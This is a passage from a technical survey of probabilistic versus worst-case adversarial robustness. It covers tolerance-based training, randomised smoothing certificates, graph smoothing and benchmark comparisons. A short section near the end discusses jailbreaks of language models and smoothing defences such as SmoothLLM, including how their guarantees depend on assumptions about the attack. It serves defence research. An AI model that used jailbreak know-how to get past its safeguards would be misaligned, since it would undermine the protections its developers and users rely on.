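For any fixed dimension d, v approaches ε as ρ approaches zero, so there is no sudden jump at ρ = 0. A jump appears when d goes to infinity before ρ goes to zero. For images, d is already so large that any ρ large enough to estimate by sampling is still far from the worst case. Checking that the failure rate is below one in a million, for example, takes about 3 million draws per image without a failure.

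### How many training examples each criterion needs

Proposition 4.2 of Robey and colleagues uses the VC dimension to address how much data is needed. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples on which a class of classifiers can produce every possible pattern of outcomes. The higher it is, the more training examples are needed before performance on them reliably predicts performance on new ones.

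The construction uses m inputs whose neighbourhoods don't overlap. Each classifier has its own set of tiny pockets in these neighbourhoods where it fails, and some classifier produces each possible division of the inputs into vulnerable and safe. When no failures are tolerated (ρ = 0), every pocket counts, so the VC dimension of the robust loss is at least m. Once ρ reaches some small value ρ₀, the pockets are too small to count, and the VC dimension is 1.

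The number m is about log₂(1/ρ₀) + 1, which rounds up to 11 for ρ₀ = 0.001 and 21 for ρ₀ = 0.000001. The saving grows only with the logarithm of 1/ρ₀, although Robey and colleagues describe it as exponential. The classifiers also depend on ρ₀, so the result shows only that a tolerance can reduce the amount of data needed for some problems.

Tolerating some failures can also make no difference. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) prove that for every ρ with 0 ≤ ρ < 1, there is a class of classifiers with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under this criterion. A proper learner is a training method that must return a classifier from the class it started with, as ordinary neural network training does.

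Besides the hidden pockets, their construction gives every neighbourhood a region of failures with probability exactly ρ, which all the classifiers share. Each input is then just within the tolerance, and any further pocket, however small, puts it over the limit. For any number of training examples, there is a data distribution for which some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, yet the learner has at least a 1-in-7 chance of returning a classifier that fails the criterion on more than an eighth of inputs.

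The hard cut-off at ρ causes this problem. Raman and colleagues show that proper learning works for every class of finite VC dimension if the loss rises gradually with the failure rate, as min(q(x)/ρ, 1) does. This loss is the CVaR of the 0-1 loss, so CVaR, the convenient replacement for the ρ-essential supremum, is also easier to learn. The number of examples their guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to 1/ρ², so reducing the tolerance from 10% to 1% multiplies it by more than 100.

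Learning also becomes possible if we keep the hard cut-off but compare the learned classifier with the best one at a stricter tolerance ρ*. The number of examples needed then grows roughly with 1/(ρ − ρ*)².

Another of their theorems applies to a learner that minimises the worst-case error on its training examples. With enough examples, the share of new inputs whose failure rate exceeds ρ is at most slightly above the lowest worst-case error that any classifier in the class can achieve. This holds for any fixed distribution of perturbations, even one unknown to the learner, but the theorem does not cover an opponent who picks the distribution after seeing the trained network. Again, the required number of examples goes to infinity as ρ goes to zero.

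### Misclassified inputs that count as robust

The loss of Robey and colleagues is flawed because it depends only on the perturbed inputs, as Bungert and colleagues noticed by drawing decision boundaries. If the network mislabels a photograph but correctly labels at least a share 1 − ρ of its perturbed copies, the loss is zero. A thin spike of the wrong label can therefore reach exactly to a training point without increasing the loss.

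Their correction counts an input as a failure if the network mislabels the input itself or if more than a share ρ of its perturbations fail. The corrected risk splits into two parts:

corrected risk = ordinary error rate + share of correctly classified inputs with q(x) > ρ

The second part involves only inputs near the decision boundary. Bungert and colleagues show that, for smooth boundaries, this part divided by ε approaches a weighted length of the boundary (or area, in higher dimensions) as ε shrinks. Training with a tolerance then amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on long boundaries, and worst-case training can be viewed the same way.

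The correction matters for the claim that ρ interpolates between ordinary and worst-case training. If we replace the hard cut-off with min(q(x)/ρ, 1) and let ρ grow without limit, the corrected risk approaches the ordinary error rate, while the original risk approaches zero for every classifier.

At the other end, as ρ approaches zero, the lowest achievable risk converges to the lowest worst-case risk, under mild conditions on the noise. The best classifiers need not converge to worst-case optimal ones. Bungert and colleagues give an example with three points on a line, which works with these numbers and ε = 1:

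| Point | Position | Correct label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| b | 0.9 | 0 | 20% |
| c | 2.5 | 1 | 40% |

The neighbourhoods of b and c overlap, so no classifier can be robust at both. The best option is to give up robustness at b, which gives a worst-case risk of 20%. Another classifier returns 1 throughout the neighbourhood of c and at the single point b, and 0 everywhere else. Its risk under the essential supremum is also 20%, because b has probability zero in the neighbourhood of a. But an opponent can move a to b and change the predicted label, so the classifier's worst-case risk is 60%.

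Bungert and colleagues avoid this by changing the noise. They draw a perturbation uniformly half of the time and a real data point from the neighbourhood otherwise. The point b then has a probability of 1/6 around a, so the failure counts at small tolerances. With noise like this, any limit of the best classifiers is also optimal in the worst case, apart from differences on a set of probability zero.

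These are theorems about ideal classifiers. When Bungert and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the corrected method, lowering ρ did not bring them steadily closer to worst-case robustness:

| ρ in training | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy under PGD | Images classified correctly on at least about 99% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.5% | 1.9% | 81.2% |
| 0.3 | 90.4% | 11.8% | 80.9% |
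| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.1% | 78.8% |
| 0.01 | 80.7% | 0.2% | 68.8% |

The most surprising result is in the last column, where training for a tolerance of 1% did worst at that same tolerance. This is consistent with the problem of using 20 draws per input, since these experiments reused the settings of Robey and colleagues. On handwritten digits, accuracy under PGD was very low at every tolerance, though it was higher at the two smaller ones (12% to 14%) than at the two larger ones (2% to 3%).

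Misclassified inputs with mostly correct neighbours also occur in practice. Bungert and colleagues drew 100 perturbations around each CIFAR-10 image that a network misclassified. For the vast majority of these images, the network misclassified all 100 perturbations too, but for some it classified nearly all of them correctly. The corrected training did not clearly reduce the number of such images, which Bungert and colleagues attribute to the small samples that both methods use to estimate CVaR.

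### Limits from overlapping classes

Some inputs have no certain label, such as a blurry photograph that could show a cat or a dog. People disagree to some degree about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve given this uncertainty. In *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, Zhang and Sun (2024) study how the Bayes error limits the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust up to a tolerance ρ.

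The limit is provably less strict than for worst-case robustness, and it loosens as the tolerated share of failures, ρ, grows. For example, consider two inputs on a line with different labels, each with a neighbourhood of length 2ε. Worst-case robustness requires that the neighbourhoods not overlap, so the inputs must be about 2ε apart. If a share ρ of each neighbourhood may be misclassified, the neighbourhoods can overlap by 4ρε, so a distance of 1.6ε is enough at ρ = 0.1. When the neighbourhoods are ℓ2 balls in 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary halfway between the inputs makes a distance of only about 0.05ε enough at the same ρ.

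Zhang and Sun also show that the best classifier under this criterion gives each input the most common label in its neighbourhood. Every input on which such a classifier is robust up to the tolerance is also robust in the worst case within a smaller neighbourhood. On the line, this is because shifting the neighbourhood by a distance s replaces only a share s/(2ε) of it. If one label fills at least 90% of the neighbourhood, it keeps its majority for every shift below 0.8ε.

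Here average-case robustness does imply worst-case robustness, provided the majority rule holds everywhere. It fails at the narrow spikes in the counterexample to Lemma 3.2, because almost all points around a spike have the other output. The smaller neighbourhood also shrinks in high dimensions. With a flat boundary, ρ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, its radius is about 2.3% of ε.

### Probabilistic adversarial training

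Zhang and colleagues introduced a training method that searches for harmful perturbations but gives less weight to the most extreme ones. They derive it from a lower bound on the probability that random noise causes no failure. Let p be the noise distribution around an input, and let v be a second distribution with density e^(c × loss)/Z, which concentrates on inputs where the network does badly. Here c is a positive constant and Z makes the total probability 1. The bound is

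1 − q(x) ≥ 1 − ( log Z − H − KL ) / γ*

where H is the entropy of p, a measure of how spread out it is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from v, a measure of how much they differ, and γ* is the lowest value of c × loss at any failure. The idea is to push the two distributions apart, so that noise rarely lands where the network fails.

The bound is simpler than it looks. Writing out the divergence gives

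KL = log Z − H − c × E[ loss ]

and substituting this leaves

q(x) ≤ E[ loss ] / ( lowest loss at any failure )

When the network fails, some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one, so the correct label has a probability of at most 1/2 and the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. By Markov's inequality, the failure rate under noise is therefore at most the average loss under noise divided by ln 2. If that average loss is 0.05, the failure rate is at most 7.2%.

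Improving the bound requires lowering the average loss under noise, which ordinary training on noisy images does. Zhang and colleagues also aim to lower this loss, but they use a sampler that starts from a random image, then repeatedly adds a little noise and moves the image towards the original and towards higher loss. The resulting perturbations are both small and harmful. To correct for the bias towards harmful perturbations, they weight each sample by e^(−c × loss). They prove that the weighted gradient converges to the gradient of the average loss under noise as the number of samples per image grows.

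The practical algorithm follows this derivation only loosely. It draws one perturbation per image and compares different images within a batch. The theoretical weights would nearly eliminate the difficult images in that comparison, so Zhang and colleagues replace c with a much smaller number, such as 0.001. An image with a loss of 10 then gets only 1% less weight than an image with a loss of 0, which makes the method close to unweighted adversarial training with randomly sampled attacks.

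Compared with training on PGD attacks, it made networks more robust to noise and less robust to PGD. CIFAR-100 in the table below is a set of photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and the failure rates are for the largest noise scale tested:

| Data and network | Training | Accuracy without perturbation | Failure rate under noise | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | PGD | 82.0% | 23.0% | 45.8% |
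| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Probabilistic | 82.4% | 19.4% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | PGD | 49.6% | 41.0% | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | Probabilistic | 50.0% | 32.9% | 17.3% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the weights. Removing the weights raised the failure rate on CIFAR-100 from 32.9% to 36.0% for the wide network, but made almost no difference for ResNet18. Three percentage points is a surprisingly large effect if the weights differ by about 1%, and some of it may be chance variation between training runs.

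### Is worst-case training overcautious?

Robey and colleagues argue that most of the accuracy lost in worst-case training comes from a few rare perturbations, because the training bends the decision boundary to accommodate them as if they were as likely as any others. Zhang and Sun put the accuracy loss at about 35% for training with formal worst-case guarantees and about 5% for training with a tolerance of 10%. They add that safety certification in aviation requires the probability of a violation to be below some threshold, not zero. Raman and colleagues think that an adversary who searches every perturbation is too strong and unnatural, especially in high dimensions, and replace it with a "lazy adversary" who draws one at random.

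These arguments are convincing for sensor noise. But the comparison with aviation works only if failures happen by chance, and someone attacking a malware detector searches for them deliberately. High dimension makes bad perturbations rare, but not hard to find with a gradient. The same ρ also guarantees less as the dimension grows, because it lets the decision boundary come closer to the input. In tests of the networks trained by Bungert and colleagues, nearly 79% of images withstood about 99% of random draws at ρ = 0.1, but PGD broke almost all of them.

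A tolerance can still protect against an opponent who cannot compute gradients or learn from failed attempts. If an input has a failure rate of at most ρ, someone who makes n independent random guesses succeeds with probability at most nρ. If the system blocks a user after 100 attempts, ρ = 0.0001 keeps the chance of success below 1%. This bound holds only when the guesses come from the distribution that defines ρ. An opponent who knows even roughly which direction is harmful can sample from a distribution where failures are more common, and ρ then no longer bounds the number of attempts needed.

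## Turning an average over noise into a worst-case guarantee

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from a network by choosing the label the network gives most often to randomly noised copies of an input. It uses these random draws to guarantee that no perturbation within an ℓ2 budget changes the new classifier's label. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the network, but it doesn't apply to the network itself. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the form of the guarantee that most later work uses.

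Let f be the original network, now returning a label, and let η be Gaussian noise with noise level τ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the label c with the largest P[ f(x + η) = c ]

Call this largest probability the vote share p. If f also gives the winning label to x itself, p is one minus the local failure rate of f under Gaussian noise. Whenever p is above one half, g returns the same label for every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

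R = τ × Φ⁻¹(p)

This distance is the certified radius. With a vote share of 99%, it is 2.33τ.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error. If the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance t from x, then p = Φ(t/τ), and the certified radius is exactly t. Smoothing changes no labels here, because more than half of the noisy copies land on x's side of the boundary.

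For a network with curved boundaries, the formula gives only an estimate for f but a proved lower bound for g.

### The worst network with a given vote share

Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. We know that the winning label has a vote share of at least p at x, and we want the lowest share it could have at x + δ. The noisy copies of x + δ follow the same bell-shaped distribution as those of x, shifted by δ. At any point z, the ratio of the new density to the old one is

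exp( (δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / τ² )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it increases in that direction.

Let H be the half-space of points that lie no farther than τ × Φ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of δ. Noisy copies of x land in H with probability p. Adding δ to x moves it a distance ‖δ‖ toward the edge of H, so noisy copies of x + δ land in H with probability Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/τ ).

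Now let V be the region where f returns the winning label, whatever its shape. Write P for probabilities under the noise around x and P′ for those around x + δ, and let k be the density ratio on the edge of H. The ratio is above k outside H and at most k inside it. The part that V and H share cancels, which gives

P′(V) − P′(H) = P′(V outside H) − P′(H outside V)
≥ k × [ P(V outside H) − P(H outside V) ]
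= k × [ P(V) − P(H) ] ≥ 0

Of the networks with this vote share at x, the one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ loses the most votes. This is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. The label keeps more than half the votes as long as Φ⁻¹(p) is greater than ‖δ‖/τ, or equivalently, ‖δ‖ is less than R.

The radius is larger if we also know that the runner-up's vote share is at most p₂:

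R = (τ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

If the winner gets 60% of the votes and the runner-up gets 10%, this formula gives 0.77τ, while the simpler formula gives 0.25τ. Most implementations use the simpler formula.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the network with the flat boundary would change its label just beyond R. Trained networks are usually less fragile than that. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with τ = 0.25 and found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images and within 2R for 53%.

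### Why the vote changes slowly

The original network can change its label over an arbitrarily short distance, because its answer depends on a single point. The vote share is an average over a cloud of points with a width of about τ, and after a small step the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) use this to prove the certificate a second way in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They show that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/τ per unit of distance for any original network, even one with no Lipschitz constant. The vote share can therefore change by at most about 0.4/τ per unit, so a step of a tenth of τ changes it by at most 4 percentage points.

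The spikes that refuted Lemma 3.2, which extend 0.001 to each side of every even number, disappear under smoothing. With τ = 0.5, even an input at the centre of a spike has only 0.16% of its noisy copies land in a spike, so g returns 0 everywhere and has no failures. At x = 3, g has a certified radius of 1.67, although f fails at a distance of 0.999.

Smoothing can also bring failures closer to the original image. The network with 3,072 inputs in an earlier example fails on everything farther than 5.71 from the original image. With τ = 0.1, most noisy copies fail once the input has moved by about 1.4, so g changes its label there. We can't conclude anything about f from a certificate for g.

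Combined with Markov's inequality, the certificate gives a correct version of what the lemma was meant to provide. Let A be the expected vulnerability of f under Gaussian noise, counting every change of label as a failure. Within an ℓ2 budget ε, g can fail only around inputs whose local failure rate is at least Φ(−ε/τ). The worst-case vulnerability of g is therefore at most

A / Φ(−ε/τ)

If A is 1%, the bound is 6.3% for a budget of τ and 44% for 2τ. For 3τ, it exceeds 100% and is useless.

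### A certificate from 100,000 noisy copies

Nobody can compute the vote share of a large network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common label.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a binomial lower bound on the vote share, with an error allowance of 0.1%.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

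Step 2 needs new copies because choosing the label and counting its votes on the same draws would bias the count upwards.

Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same label. The lower bound is the vote share at which this would happen only 0.1% of the time:

0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.999931

The certified radius is therefore Φ⁻¹(0.999931) × τ, or about 3.81τ. With τ = 0.25, that is an ℓ2 distance of 0.95. If 1,000 of the copies had received other labels, the bound would be 98.9% and the radius 2.29τ.

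Even a perfectly stable network cannot get a radius above 3.81τ from 100,000 copies, and more sampling raises this ceiling only slowly:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50τ |
| 1,000 | 2.46τ |
| 10,000 | 3.20τ |
| 100,000 | 3.81τ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35τ |

Cohen and colleagues put the cost of a radius of 4τ at roughly 100,000 copies. By their own formula, it takes about 218,000.

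### Two sources of error, and the option to abstain

The confidence bound can fail. With an error allowance of 0.1%, the certified radius may be too large in up to one certificate in a thousand on average. This risk comes from the random samples drawn during certification, so a later attack cannot increase it.

The second error happens at run time, because the certificate is for the exact smoothed classifier and a deployed system can only approximate it with a new vote on each input. Cohen and colleagues have the system abstain if the top label's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. At an error allowance of 0.1%, if 100 copies split their votes between two labels, the top label needs at least 67. On ImageNet with τ = 0.25, the system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

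An attacker may be able to make the system abstain most of the time with a perturbation slightly shorter than R, which can leave the correct label with just over half the votes. If abstaining is harmful, the designer can claim a smaller radius. For example, if an image is certified to 3.81τ, a perturbation of length 3τ still leaves the correct label with at least Φ(0.81), or 79%, of the votes. With that share, a vote over 100 noisy copies will nearly always return the correct label instead of abstaining.

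### Computation and lost accuracy

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics processor. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). An ordinary prediction with 100 noisy copies took only 0.15 seconds, but it still required 100 runs of the network instead of one.

*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then uses a calibration set to convert its predictions into radii that are correct with high probability. Such calibration normally requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration set, whereas the sampled certificate is valid for any input.

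The noise also costs accuracy. A larger τ allows larger radii but hides more of the image. With τ = 0.25 on a 224-by-224 colour image, typical noise has a length of about 97, almost 200 times the radius of 0.5 in the first row below. The base network has to learn from noisy images to cope with this. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated:

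| ℓ2 radius on ImageNet | τ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

The paper also reports 19% at a radius of 2.0, listing the noise level as τ = 0.5. The largest radius that can be certified at that noise level with 100,000 copies is 1.91, so the result probably came from τ = 1.0.

### The ℓ∞ radius in high dimension

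An ℓ2 certificate with radius R also covers an ℓ∞ budget of R/√d, because changing each of the d input values by at most R/√d gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most R. For a 224-by-224 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 gives an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0013, about a third of a grey level. On CIFAR-10, covering the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The best classifiers of Salman and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 25% at a radius of 1.75, even with extra data and adversarial training against the smoothed classifier.

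Other kinds of noise don't avoid this limit. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) proves that no smoothing distribution can certify useful accuracy beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d if the certificate uses only the label probabilities. This holds even if the distribution varies with the input. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine et al., 2020) finds the same rate for a broad class of noise drawn independently for each pixel. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, while uniform noise from an ℓ∞ box can certify a radius of at most order 1/d.

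Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) show in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that guaranteeing an ℓ∞ budget ε for every base network requires noise with a standard deviation of order √d × ε on 99% of pixels, where d is the input dimension. Ignoring constants, a budget of 8/255 on a 224-by-224 colour image requires noise with a standard deviation about 12 times the full range of a pixel. They conclude that the noise will eventually overwhelm the image as d grows.

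For photographs, this conclusion may be somewhat too pessimistic. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 image gives a 56-by-56 image with a quarter of the noise level. The larger image can therefore withstand four times the noise level, which offsets its four times larger √d. The ℓ∞ radius shrinks when the added dimensions carry new information, but not when they repeat neighbouring pixels.

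### Smoothing for graphs

Gaussian noise makes little sense for an edge that either exists or doesn't. For binary data, *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) randomly flips entries instead. Flipping every entry with the same probability would ruin most graphs, because they have far more absent edges than present ones. In Cora-ML, a citation graph similar to Cora, a flip probability of 1% would add about 28 random edges per node, although the average node has only six. Their sparse smoothing therefore flips zeros with a low probability and ones with a higher probability.

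The certificate follows the Neyman–Pearson argument, with sums in place of half-spaces. Entries the attacker doesn't change have the same noise before and after the attack, so they cancel from the density ratio. If the attacker changes r entries, the ratio depends only on how many of those entries the noise flips. This leaves r + 1 cases to check, however large the graph is. To find the worst network, we assign the winning label's votes first to the cases whose probability falls by the largest factor after the attack.

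Suppose the noise adds each absent feature with probability 1% and deletes each present one with probability 60%, and the winning label gets 95% of the votes across noisy copies of the input. If an attacker adds one feature, the share of noisy copies without that feature falls from 99% to 60%. In the worst case, all the winning votes come from copies without the feature, and the label's vote share falls to 0.95 × 0.60/0.99, or 58%. That is still a majority, so the label survives one addition. A second addition would lower the bound to 35%, which is too low to guarantee the label.

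Deletions do less damage than additions. In the worst case, the 5% of votes against the label come from copies that lack the deleted features, and each deletion makes these copies 0.99/0.60 = 1.65 times as common. After four deletions, the opposing votes are at most 0.05 × 1.65⁴, or 37%, which is below half, so the label cannot change. After five, the bound is 61%. The same 95% vote share certifies four deletions or one addition.

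The results of Bojchevski and colleagues for a graph convolutional network on Cora-ML show the same asymmetry. These are the largest certified numbers of changes to the node features, averaged over nodes:

| Probability of adding | Probability of deleting | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 1% | 60% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 1% | 80% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
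| 0% | 80% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Changes to edges were harder to certify than changes to features, and added edges were the hardest, since a few new neighbours can outweigh a node's existing ones. Certifying all the test nodes took less than 25 minutes with a million samples and 99% confidence. For ImageNet pictures with 256 possible values per entry, checking so few cases also cut the calculation after sampling from four days to 2.5 milliseconds. Certified accuracy stayed the same, at 54% for one changed entry and 18% for seven.

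Abbahaddou and colleagues applied sparse smoothing to GCORN and to an ordinary graph convolutional network on Cora. GCORN had the higher certified accuracy for every number of added and deleted features they tried. These certificates are worst-case evidence, unlike their sampled estimates of expected vulnerability. But the certificates apply to the smoothed versions of both models, and their budget counts flipped features, whereas the budget in Theorem 4.1 limits continuous changes.

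### Certified results up to 2026

The largest improvement since 2019 came from better base networks. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) use an existing diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy, then give the result to an ordinary classifier. The two models together serve as f, and the proof still holds because it assumes nothing about f. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to 71%.

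The denoiser introduces errors that are absent from an ordinary classifier's training data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle these errors and reports significantly better ℓ2 certificates on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues (2026) choose a separate noise level τ for each input instead of using one for all. The proof requires τ to stay the same when the attacker moves the input, so they smooth the choice of τ as well. They report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at ℓ2 radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The standard setting in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) is 10,000 noisy copies with an error allowance of 0.1%, which limits the radius to 3.2τ.

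*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the input. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing at nearly ten times the speed. A certificate still needs a true lower bound on the vote share, so the certificate's reliability depends on how the method controls the linear approximation's error. Wizwand's leaderboard *Certified Robustness on ImageNet* (2026) lists 71.6% certified accuracy for the method at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, where ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

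| Work | Metric and radius on ImageNet | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | ℓ2, 0.5 | 49% |
| Salman and colleagues | ℓ2, 0.5 | 56% |
| Carlini and colleagues | ℓ2, 0.5 | 71% |
| Yang and colleagues | ℓ1, 0.5 | 60% |
| *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* | ℓ1, 0.5 | 71.6% |

The last result is a smaller advance than it looks. A perturbation's ℓ2 length is never greater than its ℓ1 length, so the 71% that Carlini and colleagues certified for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also holds for an ℓ1 radius of 0.5.

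### Language models

Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adding Gaussian noise to a token has no clear meaning. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason the theory for images doesn't carry over directly. Most of the work concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse.

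SmoothLLM, a defence described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are jailbroken. Its certificate assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning it fails whenever at least k characters of the adversarial text change. If each copy independently has an 80% chance of having that many characters changed, there is a 99.4% probability that at least half of ten copies are harmless.

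The assumption is about the attack, which the defender doesn't control. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that it rarely holds for two well-known attacks, because their success rates decay exponentially, rather than dropping to zero, as more characters change. The paper therefore lets an attack succeed with some small probability even after k changes. If that probability is 10%, the guarantee in the example falls from 99.4% to 96.6%. This weaker assumption is more realistic, but the 10% has to come from tests on known attacks, and a new attack could be less sensitive to changed characters.

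*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences theoretically and presents a defence that works on any language model, including closed ones. A radius measured in changed characters or tokens would still be a poor match for the threat, since an attacker can rephrase a whole request without changing its meaning.

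## What networks score when both kinds of robustness are measured

The evidence about ordinary networks, which smoothing certificates do not cover, consists mostly of scores measured under random perturbations or under attack. Researchers use these scores to argue for three claims: that a good score on random perturbations implies a good score under attack, that networks which do better on one tend to do better on the other, and that training for one improves the other. The data refute the first claim and give mixed support to the other two.

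### Good scores on random perturbations, almost none under attack

In 2022, Robey and colleagues compared ten training methods on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They drew perturbations uniformly from each image's neighbourhood and also attacked each image with PGD. These are four of the ten networks:

| Training | Accuracy without perturbation | Average accuracy on random draws | Images robust to 99% of perturbations | Accuracy under PGD |
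|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| On random noise | 94.21% | 91.15% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| With a tolerance ρ | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
| On PGD attacks | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |

The network trained with a tolerance, which is the paper's own method, has the best score of all ten for robustness to 99% of perturbations (88.55%) and the worst under PGD (0.71%). Both percentages cover the same test images, so at least 88.55 − 0.71 = 87.84% of the images withstood 99% of random perturbations even though PGD found one that fooled the network. This gap occurs in a real network with respectable accuracy, as well as in the function with narrow spikes, the artificial counterexample to Lemma 3.2.

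The average accuracy comes from 100 random draws per image. If the 99% score uses the same draws, an image passes when at most one draw fails, so an image with a true failure rate of 2% still passes 40% of the time. The 88.55% figure may therefore be a little too high, but sampling error cannot explain a gap of 88 percentage points.

The results on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, are similar at the same budget. The network trained with a tolerance scored 91.74% for robustness to 99% of perturbations and 3.11% under PGD, compared with 83.82% and 44.89% for the PGD-trained network. (The paper also prints 83.82% for a second method, so one of the two may be an error.) On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, the scores were 98.54% and 26.03%, compared with 98.34% and 94.45%. The two networks differ by 0.2 points on random perturbations and by 68 points under attack. On all three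 data sets, someone who expected an attacker but looked only at the random perturbations would choose the network that is less robust to attack.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, made such comparisons on a much larger scale, with 229 networks, ten architectures and seven data sets. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, a ResNet18 trained by the method of Robey and colleagues, kept the correct label on 98.67% of random draws around the images it had classified correctly. The ℓ∞ budget for these draws was 0.03, just under 8/255. Its accuracy under attack depended heavily on the attack:

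| Attack | Trained with a tolerance | Trained on PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 41.79% | 50.86% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 33.45% | 49.46% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 20 steps | 0.0% | 49.18% |

The first row overstates the worst-case robustness of the network trained with a tolerance, which appears there to be most of what adversarial training gives. In the second row, ten more PGD steps lowered its score by 8 points and the adversarially trained network's by only 1.4. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which lowers the correct label's lead in the raw scores instead of raising the cross-entropy loss, fooled the network trained with a tolerance on every image. A plausible explanation is that this network's softmax output had saturated, which leaves PGD with almost no gradient to follow.

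This also casts doubt on a graph by Robey and colleagues in which accuracy under attack rises as they lower ρ. The rise may be real, but testing with PGD alone cannot establish it.

### Whether the two scores rise and fall together

A weaker claim is that the two scores correlate, meaning that networks rank similarly on both. The Spearman correlation measures how similar the two rankings are. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

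For the ten CIFAR-10 networks of Robey and colleagues, the sign of the correlation between average-case robustness and accuracy under PGD depends on which average-case score is used. With robustness to 99% of perturbations, the correlation is 0.10, or 0.52 if the network trained with a tolerance is left out. With average accuracy on randomly drawn perturbations, it is −0.75 over all ten networks. This average also counts images that the network got wrong before any perturbation, and adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by about ten points.

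Across the ten CIFAR-10 networks in the main table of *PRBench*, accuracy on random draws and accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack have a correlation of 0.38. The seven networks trained on attacks all beat the other three on both scores. Within those seven, however, the correlation is −0.83. Their scores on random draws range only from 99.27% to 99.68%, and these differences could partly be chance, so the score on random draws doesn't help in choosing among them.

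The clearest agreement comes from graph neural networks. Abbahaddou and colleagues compared GCORN with an ordinary graph convolutional network and four earlier defences. They added Gaussian noise to the node features at two noise levels and also ran a PGD attack. The accuracies on Cora are averages over ten runs:

| Network | Noise, τ = 0.5 | Noise, τ = 1 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.4% | 41.7% | 54.1% |
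| GCN-k | 69.2% | 46.3% | 58.3% |
| RobustGCN | 71.6% | 52.8% | 62.5% |
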